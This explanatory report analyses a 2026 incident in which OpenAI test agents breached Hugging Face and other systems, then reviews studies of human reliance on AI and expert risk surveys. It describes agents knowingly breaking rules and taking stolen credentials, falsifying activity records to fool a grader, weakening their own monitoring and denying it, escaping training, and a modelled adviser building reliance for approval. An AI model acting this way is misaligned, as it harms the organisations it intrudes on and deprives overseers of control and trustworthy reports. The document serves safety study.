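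The agents often recognised that they were breaking the rules. One reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few refused to take part. When an agent asked whether it could email a researcher to request access to private data, another vetoed the idea as manipulation of a real person. But these concerns rarely changed what the agents did. Wijk and colleagues found that between three and six agents considered alerting a human, but none tried to.

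Wijk and colleagues found that about 7% of the agents they studied also falsified small parts of their own activity records. The agents did this to fool the grader, and their reasoning included very little about deceiving people. But people investigating an incident depend on the same records, so more extensive falsification could mislead them even if the agents only meant to fool the grader.

OpenAI set the scope of the investigation and could remove non-public information from the report, although Wijk and colleagues say that no undisclosed removal affected their conclusions. They had six days on site and couldn't run the internal model that did about 95% of the work in the attack. They relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved, to get through about 1,300 very long transcripts. The model made mistakes, and they couldn't rule out that it had misled them.

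### Other breaches

Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity tests going back to April, according to Anadolu. One of the models published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. Google and Meta also had breaches during testing. In June an AI agent gained access to a portal of Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older and disabled people, but the government learned of it only in September.

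OpenAI's agents reached other organisations too. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* mentions a hacked Australian government website. Inc. Russia reports that California's suit also names the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, and RubyGems, a public library of software. It also reports the state's claim that OpenAI has notified dozens of organisations of intrusions, some of which exposed employees' personal data. The suit further alleges that agents entered a foreign government's databases containing health information. No court has yet tested these claims.

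In September OpenAI adopted a framework for disclosing such incidents and published six more (Fried and Sabin, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, 2026). In October it said that its agents had weakened its internal monitoring while carrying out tasks, and that one of them then denied doing so (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026). It made a further disclosure on 18 November, two days after California sued.

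The table compares the cases with the clearest dates. A dash marks an open point.

| Case | Harm | Time to detection | Who detected it | Reversible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's software service, May to July | Unapproved messages and internet access, then a crash | About two weeks for the first signs, which did not stop the tests | OpenAI | Only briefly; agents set up a new message board about a day after tests resumed |
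| Hugging Face, July | Stolen credentials and private data, costly repairs | About two days for Hugging Face, nine for OpenAI | Hugging Face | Access yes, copied data no |
| OpenAI's research computers, July | Administrator access to a cluster | Six days after agents turned back to OpenAI's systems | OpenAI | Largely, by rebuilding |
| Anthropic's tests, from April | Three organisations breached | Up to about three months | Anthropic, in a review after the Hugging Face incident | – |
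| Medicare portal, June | Unauthorised access | About three months until the government knew | – | – |

The most important figure in such a table can be how long it took the victim to learn of the intrusion. A developer that finds an intrusion can stop its agent, but only the system's owner can check what else the agent left there. CNA's *California sues OpenAI over AI models’ cyberattacks on Hugging Face, other companies* says that AI companies have often disclosed breakouts weeks or months later, in some cases only after independent researchers had discovered them.

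### How many incidents there have been

After the Hugging Face attack, METR had documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. California alleges that OpenAI alone lost control of its agents at least 80 times and disclosed only 27 of those cases. If that is true, a count based on OpenAI's public statements would have missed about two thirds of them.

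OpenAI disputes what the number means. According to 韓, in *OpenAI被指隱瞞80宗事故 遭加州控告漠視公眾安全*, its spokesperson Drew Pusateri said that most of the cases were low-level and had limited effects, and that the suit blames one company for a problem all the leading laboratories share. The objection is fair when applied to the count, which depends on what qualifies as an incident. One list may include a blocked attempt to reach a website, while another includes only successful intrusions. The attack on Hugging Face could count as one incident or as 700.

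Incident counts also depend heavily on how many incidents developers detect and publish. Suppose developer A has 100 incidents in a year, detects 80 and publishes them all. Developer B has 400, detects 40 and publishes half. B appears to have a quarter as many incidents as A, although it has four times as many. Public catalogues such as the AI Incident Database rely largely on news reports, so they also over-represent famous companies and dramatic incidents. A rise in reported incidents after July could reflect more misbehaviour, better monitoring or greater interest from journalists.

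Even a complete list of incidents wouldn't give a failure rate without the number of tasks the agents attempted. Eighty incidents would be much more alarming in a thousand runs than in a billion, although a single serious one could still matter more than all the others.

Counts can also overstate the problem if they include every incident that people blame on AI. In November, people blamed AI for outages without evidence. Their suspicion was understandable after a summer of real break-ins, but ordinary software faults often cause outages, as the CrowdStrike update did in 2024. Investigators need records that connect an agent to the damage, like the credentials that linked OpenAI's tests to Hugging Face.

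### How the five conditions held up

Harm was limited in the well-documented cases, but the reasons are only partly reassuring. At Hugging Face, one agent held a key that would have let it restart or delete the company's machines. It decided not to do either, because its instructions didn't cover this and it judged the ethical risk too great, but it kept using other stolen credentials. The agent's own restraint limited the damage in that case, and no barrier that people had built would have stopped it from restarting or deleting the machines.

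The agents' failures were far from independent. Over 90% of the agents active on the message board during the main phase of the attack took part in it, and most ran on the same model. Communication made the problem worse. Suppose each of 700 isolated agents has a 1% chance of finding a usable credential. About seven will find one and the rest will not. If the agents share what they find, there is about a 99.9% chance that all 700 will have one. A failure rate measured on single agents would therefore be a poor guide to how such a group behaves.

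The failure also passed from one model to another. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found material that earlier agents had left in OpenAI's systems and used it to regain administrator access. OpenAI had also trained the model behind most of the attack while the first message board existed, and this kind of communication between agents became more common during a training run that contributed to that model. Cleaning up after one group of agents may therefore not be enough if other agents have already learned from them.

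Hugging Face detected the incident, but OpenAI mostly missed it because it didn't recognise what its alerts meant. OpenAI says its current system for monitoring agents' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, since the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI improved the monitor using what it learned from this incident, so catching the same incident again is an easy test.

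Engineers could reverse most of the damage by cutting off access and rebuilding the machines, but they couldn't take back copied data. Recovery relied on staff who could work without the failing system, and on help from other AI. Hugging Face used an open model on its own computers to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions in hours, a job it says would usually take days.

The remaining condition, that correction keeps pace with capability, depends on what the companies and the government did next.

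### Pauses, a shelved model and a voluntary accord

For two weeks, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards successful attempts at tasks, for its latest models intended for release. It delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. It began training models to stop or ask for help when a task is impossible, which directly addresses a cause of the July attack. It also now requires monitoring of written reasoning whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol are trained or tested with tools. If staff can't show within 30 minutes that one of the most severe alerts is false, they must now pause the activity. In June, the staff on call had let the agents continue after an alert.

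These measures didn't prevent another escape on 20 September, when an agent got out during a training session. Five days later OpenAI announced a pause in training and testing its most advanced models. California alleges that the pause lasted only five days and that work had resumed by 1 October. A short pause can be enough if the fault is simple and the engineers find it, but outsiders have little basis for judging whether that happened here. The state says OpenAI answered its request for documents with a 14-page letter about facts it had already disclosed.

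The shelved release is better evidence of restraint than a pause to repair test equipment, because OpenAI withheld a product over how the model behaved. The Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October because the model did not reliably stay within the scope it had been given in internal tests. According to Inc. Russia, the release of a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, was also uncertain in mid-November, although OpenAI had not confirmed that the incidents were the reason.

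On 29 September President Trump and six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It commits the companies to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, but it is voluntary and has no legal force. OpenAI has since agreed to give Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire access to its internal models and systems, which it says supports its commitments under the accord. METR, for example, will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.

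This is more access than outsiders had before July, but OpenAI still controls much of it. Apollo can study only models and training periods agreed in advance, and OpenAI may withhold material to protect security or intellectual property. The arrangement is also too new to have produced results. So far, one signatory has started to act on the accord. If a company stopped complying, the others could complain, but nobody could enforce the promise.

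The evidence doesn't yet show that correction is keeping pace with the problems. Correction after July was fast by the standards of aviation or law, and OpenAI changed its rules within weeks. But the September escape came less than a month after OpenAI published its plan of action, and later disclosures showed that agents could weaken the monitoring that much of the plan depends on.

### Security failures or losses of control

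Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, regards these incidents as significant losses of control. Others see them as ordinary security failures and say journalists and campaigners are wrong to describe them as a rebellion. In their view, a company connected risky software to a shared service, switched off safeguards to measure the software's full abilities and failed to watch it closely.

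OpenAI's findings give the sceptics some support. When it repeated the test with the instructions and controls it uses for ChatGPT, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold. That suggests much of the danger came from the test conditions. But a hundredfold reduction would still leave seven attackers where there had been 700. Those seven might never find one another, but they could if the first left a message for the rest, as one agent did on 8 July.

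The sceptics are right that "rebellion" is a poor description, because the agents were trying to pass a test and showed no wish to be free of their developer. But ordinary security failures don't usually involve software that finds unknown flaws, recruits hundreds of helpers and carries on after noting that its actions are unauthorised. A developer can also lose control of agents that aren't trying to escape its control. By the UN panel's definition, OpenAI lost control of these agents in July. The loss was temporary, because OpenAI was able to stop them once it understood what they were doing. It was also limited to one company's systems and those the agents reached.

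One of the independent investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the attack a major warning shot and possibly the last. July's agents left a detailed record and made little effort to hide from people. Future agents that left less of a record and tried harder to hide would be more difficult to investigate. That is a reason for concern, but the records from July don't establish how likely it is.

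The two readings also suggest different answers about who is responsible. Schneier asks why prosecutors haven't charged OpenAI under the US law against computer intrusion, and compares the attack to the Morris worm, an experimental program that spread out of control across the early internet in 1988. A court convicted its author, Robert Morris, who had meant it to enter other people's computers but not to damage them. But nobody at OpenAI appears to have meant the agents to enter Hugging Face's systems, and Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he strongly believed there was no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. California has instead accused OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and breaking the state's law on unfair competition. It is asking the court to change how OpenAI develops and tests its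 models, which would replace some of the company's voluntary promises with court orders.

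## Studies of people and institutions handing decisions to AI

In a gradual handover, people willingly give AI influence, whereas the agents that broke into Hugging Face took access that nobody had given them. Signs of a gradual handover should therefore appear in ordinary behaviour, such as what people ask chatbots to decide and how carefully firms check AI's work.

Studies of people and institutions handing decisions to AI measure different things. Use means only that people give AI a task. Reliance means that they follow its output without much checking, or would do worse without it. People have lost influence if they can no longer get the outcome they want when they disagree with the AI. So evidence that people rely on AI doesn't by itself show that they have lost control.

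### Conversations with Claude

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations between consumers and Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, from one week in December 2025. They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that they have false beliefs about reality, make value judgements that aren't authentically their own, or act against their own values. Their example is someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI system could mislead that person about what lives there, pressure them into caring less about it, or draft a public comment that misstates their position.

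Researchers can rarely tell from a transcript what somebody values, so the study mainly measured the potential for disempowerment. A Claude model rated this potential from none to severe. For beliefs, a severe rating meant that the chatbot confirmed a delusion or supplied fabricated information. For actions, it meant that the user handed over many decisions in different parts of life. The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had already happened, such as a user expressing regret.

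| What the chatbot may distort | Conversations with severe potential | Conversations with signs of actual harm |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 0.076% | 0.048% |
| Value judgements | Between 0.01% and 0.076% | None found |
| Actions | Between 0.01% and 0.076% | 0.018% |

Some users ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators because of beliefs Claude had endorsed. Others sent partners or relatives messages Claude had drafted and immediately regretted it. The risk depended heavily on the subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried a moderate or severe risk, compared with under 1% of conversations about software. Software conversations made up roughly 40% of all use.

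Severe cases are rare, but Sharma and colleagues calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 (0.076%) with severe potential to distort beliefs. A rate this low is sensitive to mistakes by the model that rated the conversations. If it wrongly rated one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, those mistakes would account for about two thirds of the 76,000. The figures for actual harm may be too low, since many people who regret following advice never go back to tell the chatbot.

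Users gave a thumbs-up to conversations with moderate or severe potential more often than to conversations in general. They also gave above-average ratings to conversations where they had apparently adopted false beliefs. Ratings were well below average where users had apparently made judgements or taken actions that went against their own values, and users often expressed regret in these conversations. The ratings come from a separate sample, which included distorted value judgements even though the main sample had none. User ratings are therefore a poor way to detect false beliefs, because the people who hold them don't know they are false.

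That matters because developers have long used such ratings in training. They train a preference model to predict which responses people will like, then use its predictions to reward the chatbot. The researchers tested one of Anthropic's preference models on 360 artificial prompts that invited disempowering answers. Choosing the responses it rated highest did not much change how common such answers were. This suggests that the training would neither create the problem nor correct it.

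Between late 2024 and late 2025, moderate and severe cases also became more common among rated conversations, even within the riskiest subjects. The researchers can't say why. Claude may have changed, users may have become more comfortable discussing personal troubles, or different people may have started leaving ratings.

The study mostly measures reliance, along with a few cases in which people lost influence over their own lives. It doesn't measure humanity's influence over institutions, but the researchers suggest a connection. Teams of people and AI may outcompete people working alone, and if the teams' work reflects their human members' values less faithfully, so will more of the economy and culture.

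### How assistants treat a user's decisions

An AI assistant can make it easier or harder for people to hand over decisions. In *HumanAgencyBench*, Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) tested 25 models on six kinds of behaviour that they think help users stay in charge. A language model wrote 500 test messages for each kind, and another model scored the responses, deducting points for specified faults.

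| Behaviour | What earns a high score | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Ask clarifying questions | Asking for crucial information that the user left out | 24.2% |
| Avoid value manipulation | Respecting an odd preference, such as a love of palindromes, over conventional benefits such as money | 42.1% |
| Correct misinformation | Pointing out a false statement in the user's message | 39.6% |
| Defer important decisions | Leaving a decision such as quitting a job to the user | 39.2% |
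| Encourage learning | Helping a student think without giving away the answer | 33.5% |
| Maintain social boundaries | Declining to become the user's partner or financial adviser | 33.0% |

When users asked a model to make a major life decision for them, it typically expressed some hesitation but still recommended a course of action. Anthropic's models scored best overall but worst on avoiding value manipulation.

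Newer models weren't reliably better. The latest ones asked clarifying questions far more often than most earlier models. But scores for maintaining social boundaries fell from around 90% for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 models to between 12% and 24% for Claude 4. Since the older models could already do this, the drop probably came from changes in training rather than a lack of ability.

These scores measure how assistants behave, not how much people use them, rely on them or lose influence. They also depend on disputed judgements about what is good for people. A user who asks for a decision may want one, and an assistant that refuses also overrides a choice. When Sturgeon and colleagues asked 468 people to assess some of the responses, the participants often disagreed. The test also used single messages, so it couldn't detect reliance that builds up over months.

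### An adviser that only talks

An adviser can gain influence over someone who remains free to ignore it. In *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, Oberman (2026) describes a driver who asks an assistant for directions. The directions are usually right, so the driver stops checking them and, a year later, can't work out the route alone. The driver still controls the car and wants to reach the same places, but has lost the habit of overruling the assistant.

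In Oberman's mathematical model, ε is the share of a person's behaviour that follows the advice. In each round the person does what the adviser recommends with probability ε, and otherwise does what they would have done anyway. Reliance then changes as follows:

next ε = (1 − δ)ε + η(1 − ε)

Here η is how strongly a message builds reliance and δ is how quickly reliance fades. If η is 0.01 and reliance doesn't fade, no single message makes much difference, but someone who starts with no reliance follows the advice 14% of the time after 15 messages and 63% of the time after 100.

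An adviser may have an incentive to send such messages if its developers reward it for approval. Suppose that in each round it can give either the most helpful answer or a slightly less useful one that builds reliance, perhaps by flattering the user. In Oberman's example, the second answer immediately lowers approval by 0.1 units. But people who rely on the adviser question it less and rate it more highly, so the answer also raises approval by about 0.01 units in each later round. Each round of delay reduces the value of approval to the adviser by 5%.

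With these numbers, the adviser needs 15 later rounds to make up for what it loses by building reliance. It does best by never building reliance in a 15-round conversation, but in a 16-round conversation it does better if it starts. If the relationship has no end and nobody resets the adviser's memory, it does best to keep building reliance until the person follows its advice about 47% of the time, which takes 64 messages. Testers who tried only short conversations would see an adviser that was as helpful as possible.

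Oberman considers two protections. The first is a fixed limit on the adviser's influence, which caps how much control the person can lose by relying on it. The second is to wipe the adviser's memory often enough that it never benefits from making the person rely on it. Both would make a good adviser less useful, and neither would undo the effects of advice the person has already followed.

The model explains how reliance can turn into lost influence, but it doesn't measure how often that happens. It assumes that people either follow advice or ignore it, while real people often use it to make a better plan of their own. It also assumes that reliance increases approval. The ratings of Claude are consistent with that, but the preference model that Anthropic's researchers tested did not strongly favor reliance.

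### Doctors working without AI

People may also get worse at a task they no longer do alone, a possible loss that Oberman leaves out. Budzyń and colleagues looked for this in a 2025 study of colonoscopy, in which doctors search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. Four Polish clinics had introduced AI that points out suspicious growths on the screen, but doctors still did some examinations without it.

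According to Zhou's summary of the results in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (2025), doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of patients examined without AI in the three months before the clinics introduced it, and in 22.4% of those examined without it in the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. If the drop was real, they missed adenomas in about six more patients per 100.

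Zhou is cautious about the result because the patients in the two periods differed. The researchers adjusted for the differences they could measure, but others may remain. Zhou also notes that they didn't report how long the doctors spent looking, which affects how much doctors find. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found no other study with direct evidence of skill loss.

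A later Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of AI (*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). The experienced doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more in 28.3% of examinations before AI and 27.2% afterwards. The less experienced doctors' rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% while they used AI, then fell to 36.3% after they stopped. Neither group's rate after AI differed significantly from its rate before.

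Both studies may be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI in their other examinations, while the Norwegians had stopped, so Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may be temporary. But chance or the change in patients could also partly explain the Polish result. The Norwegian data for experienced doctors are compatible with a modest decline, but not one as large as the Polish study's best estimate. Together, the studies make lasting skill loss among experienced doctors look less likely than the Polish result alone suggested.

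Both studies measure reliance, since the doctors remained in charge throughout. Patients may benefit overall. Zhou cites a review of 44 trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of patients when they used AI and 36.7% when they did not. Sharma and colleagues would not call lost skill disempowering in itself, just as sailors with satellite navigation are not disempowered by forgetting how to steer by the stars. Lost skill matters more for the condition that people can reverse failures. After the CrowdStrike update, technicians could repair computers by hand because they still knew how.

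### Code that fewer people check

Software companies have delegated more to AI than most other companies have. Anthropic said in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company added to its products and systems in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. In September it said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. People still supervise that work, and Anthropic's own models produced the ratings behind those percentages. OpenAI says it has built an "automated research intern" that can do well-defined tasks lasting a few days, while people set the research priorities.

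These figures measure use, and they come from companies that sell the product. The amount of code a model writes doesn't show who made the decisions, because an engineer may have specified the exact design before the model wrote every line, or may have written a few lines that commit the company to a model's design. To learn who is in charge, researchers have to look at what people do with the code afterwards.

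*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) studied 802 developers at a company that had told them to double their output with AI. Output per developer roughly doubled. By the end, AI had written about 90% of the company's pull requests, which are proposed changes that a colleague normally checks before they become part of the program. The number of pull requests had risen to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers had risen only 1.5-fold.

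Each reviewer's load therefore doubled, and the share of changes that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. At the start, people left 11 of every 100 changes unreviewed. If the figures cover the same periods, there were later 310 changes for every original 100, and people left about 99 of them unreviewed, nine times as many as before.

Some of the remaining reviews may also have become less thorough. The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. AI reviewed 84% of changes by the end, up from about 19%. But when people reviewed AI-written code, they left slightly more comments on it than on other code, and it took about 20% longer to go from first human review to acceptance. He and colleagues conclude that the company kept pace by letting work bypass human review rather than by reviewing faster.

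Code quality doesn't seem to have collapsed. AI use at the April 2026 level was associated with 1.8 times as many changes per developer but only 1.4 times as many reversals of earlier changes, so the share of changes that developers undid was about a fifth lower. That is encouraging, though developers can only undo a mistake after somebody notices it. If similar models write and review the code, they may overlook the same mistakes.

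One company told to double its output may not be typical. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers public code from 224 organisations involved in AI. By the end of the study period, 17% of pull requests showed traces of AI. People reviewed about 80% of the changes without such traces, and the rate for AI-assisted changes was typically eight percentage points lower. This difference disappeared once the analysis accounted for who had contributed each change.

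The exception was developers who run many agents, whom the analysis calls fleet operators. People reviewed fewer than 30% of these developers' changes. AI can't explain the whole gap, because other people had reviewed only about half of these developers' work even in early 2024, before such agents were in use. But the fall from about half to under 30% suggests that review declines most among developers who delegate the most work to AI.

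Both studies measure reliance on AI. The engineers have not lost control of their software, because they can still reject any change. But they use that power on a shrinking share of the code, and a company that no longer understands its code will find it harder to correct later.

### Adoption and jobs

AI use is growing more slowly across the wider economy than inside the companies that build it. The US Census Bureau regularly asks firms whether they have recently used AI. The share that said yes rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to figures that the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok published in August 2026. This growth is closer to the slow adoption that Narayanan and Kapoor expect than to a sudden handover.

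The survey is only a rough measure of AI use. It counts a shop whose owner once asked a chatbot to write an advertisement the same as a bank that lets AI approve loans. The figure could therefore double without anyone losing influence, or stay level while the firms already using AI handed it their most important decisions.

Employment bears more directly on the argument for gradual disempowerment, because people who do necessary work have some bargaining power. The Stanford economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used payroll records to compare jobs that AI could largely do with jobs it could not. Their August 2026 update found no widespread displacement, but employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed jobs was 19% below that of their peers.

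AI isn't the only possible reason. US interest rates rose sharply in 2022, the year ChatGPT appeared, and technology firms that had hired heavily during the pandemic began to cut back. That slowdown would have hurt young programmers even without chatbots, and programming is among the jobs most exposed to AI. In the first version of their study, in 2025, the economists allowed for this by comparing workers within the same firm, and they still found a gap of 13%. This comparison rules out problems that affect all of a firm's workers equally, but not the possibility that firms hired too many junior programmers in 2021 and then stopped hiring them.

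The Stanford figures measure demand for young people's work, which could fall before people lose influence. A graduate who becomes a nurse instead of a programmer still earns a living and can still go on strike. Kulveit and colleagues' argument would require a decline that reached most occupations and left people with no other work to move into, which the figures have not shown so far.

### Persuasion

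In a June 2026 preprint, *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford found that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters. The systems were also nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

This measures influence more directly than a survey of use does, because people gave money away. The result also weakens Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI would not be much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. It doesn't refute the prediction, because giving to charity isn't clearly against the donor's interests, but it leaves much less reason to be confident that human persuaders are already near the limit of how persuasive anyone can be.

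The experiment doesn't show that humanity as a whole lost influence. If a charity or a political party runs the system, influence passes from the people the system persuades to the people who instruct it, which would be a shift of power between humans, as in Davidson's version of the argument. Humanity as a whole would lose influence only if the people instructing the system also came to depend on AI to decide what to ask for. An experiment also measures single encounters, and outside it people hear from rival campaigns, friends and family, who may change their minds back.

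### What an index would have to track

There is no accepted index of disempowerment. David Duvenaud, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment* and the study of Claude conversations, mentioned a "Gradual Disempowerment Index" among emerging projects in an August 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin. In June 2026, *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* still called for a formal framework to define the concept clearly, even for military AI alone. Sienicki and Sienicki propose a scale from 0 to 1 for human influence, but it doesn't specify who has that influence or which decisions people can still contest.

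Oberman offers a formula for one person and one adviser. It compares what the person could have achieved alone at the start with what they can expect now:

Loss = harm from past steering + guarantees lost through reliance − benefit from a helpful adviser

Suppose someone could have secured a life worth 100 units alone. Because they followed an adviser's past advice, they could now secure only 90 alone, a loss of 10. Because they now rely on the adviser, they could be sure of only 70 if it turned against them, a further loss of 20. But the adviser is helpful, so they can expect 95, 25 more than the guaranteed 70. The total loss is 10 + 20 − 25 = 5 units.

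Although the loss is only 5, 25 of the person's 95 units depend on the adviser continuing to help. If an index included only the total, readers wouldn't see that dependence until the adviser changed. The formula would be much harder to apply to a whole society, because nobody can observe what the same society would have achieved without AI.

Most of the indicators that Kulveit and colleagues suggested, such as AI's share of GDP, would measure how much AI is used. An index that also measured reliance would need to test whether people still judge what AI gives them. Suppose officials accept 95% of an AI system's recommendations on benefit claims. This could be because the recommendations are good or because the officials have stopped reading them. An auditor could check by planting 50 seriously flawed recommendations among the real ones. The officials are still making the decisions if they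 reject 45 of these, but are mostly approving whatever the system recommends if they reject only five.

Measuring lost influence would require further tests. Auditors would have to check whether a rejection changes what happens to the claimant, and how long the office could keep working with the system switched off. They would also have to report the results separately for different groups, because the average could stay level while a few owners of AI gained the influence that everyone else lost. And they would need to give more weight to more important decisions. Otherwise a government that let people choose the wording of its letters but let AI set its budget could appear to be almost entirely under human control.

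## What experts and forecasters expect

Humanity has not lost control of AI, so there is no past rate from which to estimate the risk. Surveys and forecasting studies collect informed guesses instead. These guesses are good evidence of how widely experts disagree, but much weaker evidence of how large the risk is.

### What AI researchers answer

Since 2016, AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run four surveys of people who publish at leading AI conferences and in leading journals. Its best-known question is how likely future AI advances are to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". That covers both a takeover and a gradual handover if people never recover, but not a temporary loss of control like OpenAI's in July 2026.

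AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* came out in September 2026, but the answers date from December 2024. AI Impacts invited 19,874 people and about 10% replied, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The median answer was 10%, up from 5% in 2023.

The doubling of the median overstates how much opinion changed. People tend to answer in round numbers, so the median can jump from 5% to 10% when a few of them change their minds. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that in 2023, between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the exact question, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. In 2024, 51% did so across three versions of the question. The mean answer to the general version rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%.

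The means are much higher than the medians because some people gave very high answers. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, found that the middle 90% of the 1,321 answers to the general version in 2023 ranged from 0% to 70%. These answers differ too much for the median to be treated as a shared estimate.

One of the three versions gives "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" as the cause of the same outcome. Each respondent gets one version at random, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. In 2023 the median for the control version was 10%, twice the median for the general one. Both figures cannot be right, because a failure of control is only one of the ways AI could cause the outcome. Naming a cause probably makes the outcome easier to imagine. A change of wording can therefore double the median, an effect as large as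 the change between 2023 and 2024.

Researchers' answers about the pace of progress are even more inconsistent. In the 2024 round, they gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When AI Impacts asked about automating every occupation instead, the date for a 50% chance was 2098.

More respondents were concerned about misinformation than about loss of control. Portfolio reports that 83% saw substantial or extreme cause for concern in AI making false information easier to spread, compared with 46% for powerful AI with badly set goals. In a separate survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers, only 3% named existential risk as their main concern. Someone can put a 10% chance on catastrophe and still worry more about problems that are already here.

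### Who replies

A commenter on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) objected that researchers who don't worry about AI might never have opened the survey. The 2023 response rate was 15%, low enough that this could have skewed the results.

AI Impacts has a fairly good answer to the objection that people worried about AI risk were more likely to take its survey. It described the topic in the invitation as the future of AI progress and didn't mention risk. It also paid people to take part, and 95% of those who answered one question finished the survey. The stronger evidence is that respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines had the same 5% median as everyone else.

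Some bias could remain without changing the result much. If researchers who put the risk at 10% or more were twice as likely to reply as the others, the 51% in the 2024 sample would correspond to about 34% of all the researchers AI Impacts invited.

The sample probably also underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, because they publish less than they used to. These researchers know the most about the newest models.

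Forcing people to give a number may also hide ignorance, because someone with no basis for an estimate might still enter 5%. The newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic experts about the risk of extinction, or a comparable permanent loss of human control, before 2050. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that three mathematics professors at Chalmers, a university in Gothenburg, put the risk at 60–80%. Others called it low, and a third group said too little is known to make an estimate.

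Few surveys are recent enough to reflect the incidents of 2026. The news site Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers between 1 and 9 October. About 30% thought it very plausible that a self-improving AI system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and another 33% thought it somewhat plausible, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. The poll was small, and its wording differs too much from that of the AI Impacts survey for a comparison to show whether opinion has shifted.

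### Which catastrophe they mean

In 2021 Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett published a survey of researchers who worked on AI safety and governance. They wrote to 135 people, and 75 replied. Respondents had to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and say what kind it had probably been. The choices included a single superintelligent system taking over quickly, the two scenarios in Christiano's essay (influence-seeking systems and a gradual shift towards measurable targets), a war made worse by AI, and deliberate misuse.

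The typical respondent gave similar weight to each scenario, left a good share for scenarios not on the list, and had little confidence in the answer. So even specialists, surveyed before ChatGPT existed, saw sudden takeover as only one worry among several. A single figure for "AI risk" combines all these scenarios, although they would need different remedies.

"Catastrophe" can also mean something much smaller than extinction. In late 2025, researchers at MIT and elsewhere questioned 272 experts using the Delphi method, in which people give anonymous ratings, read one another's reasoning and then revise. The experts put the chance of catastrophe by 2030 above 10% for 18 of 24 kinds of risk, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*. But the study counted a million deaths, losses of $100 billion or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy as a catastrophe.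 The financial threshold is about 19 times the $5.4 billion that the CrowdStrike failure cost the largest US companies. A failure shared by many systems could pass that threshold even if nobody lost control of any of them for more than a week.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed specialists in AI's harms, defining its experts as people with substantial knowledge of identifying, assessing or addressing them. Where the researchers could track invitations, 163 of 826 people completed the survey.

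Careless reporting can distort a survey's results. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked its regular panel of AI experts to predict one another's opinions. On average, they expected 23% of the panel to say in 2030 that AI had followed a "rapid" scenario. According to a comment on *Introducing LEAP*, FRI first reported this as a 23% probability of the scenario itself, then corrected it after a reader pointed out the error.

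### Sceptics and worried forecasters

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament with 169 participants, about half of them subject experts and half "superforecasters", people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests. They argued in teams for months and earned rewards for persuasive explanations, but few changed their minds. At the end, the median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%.

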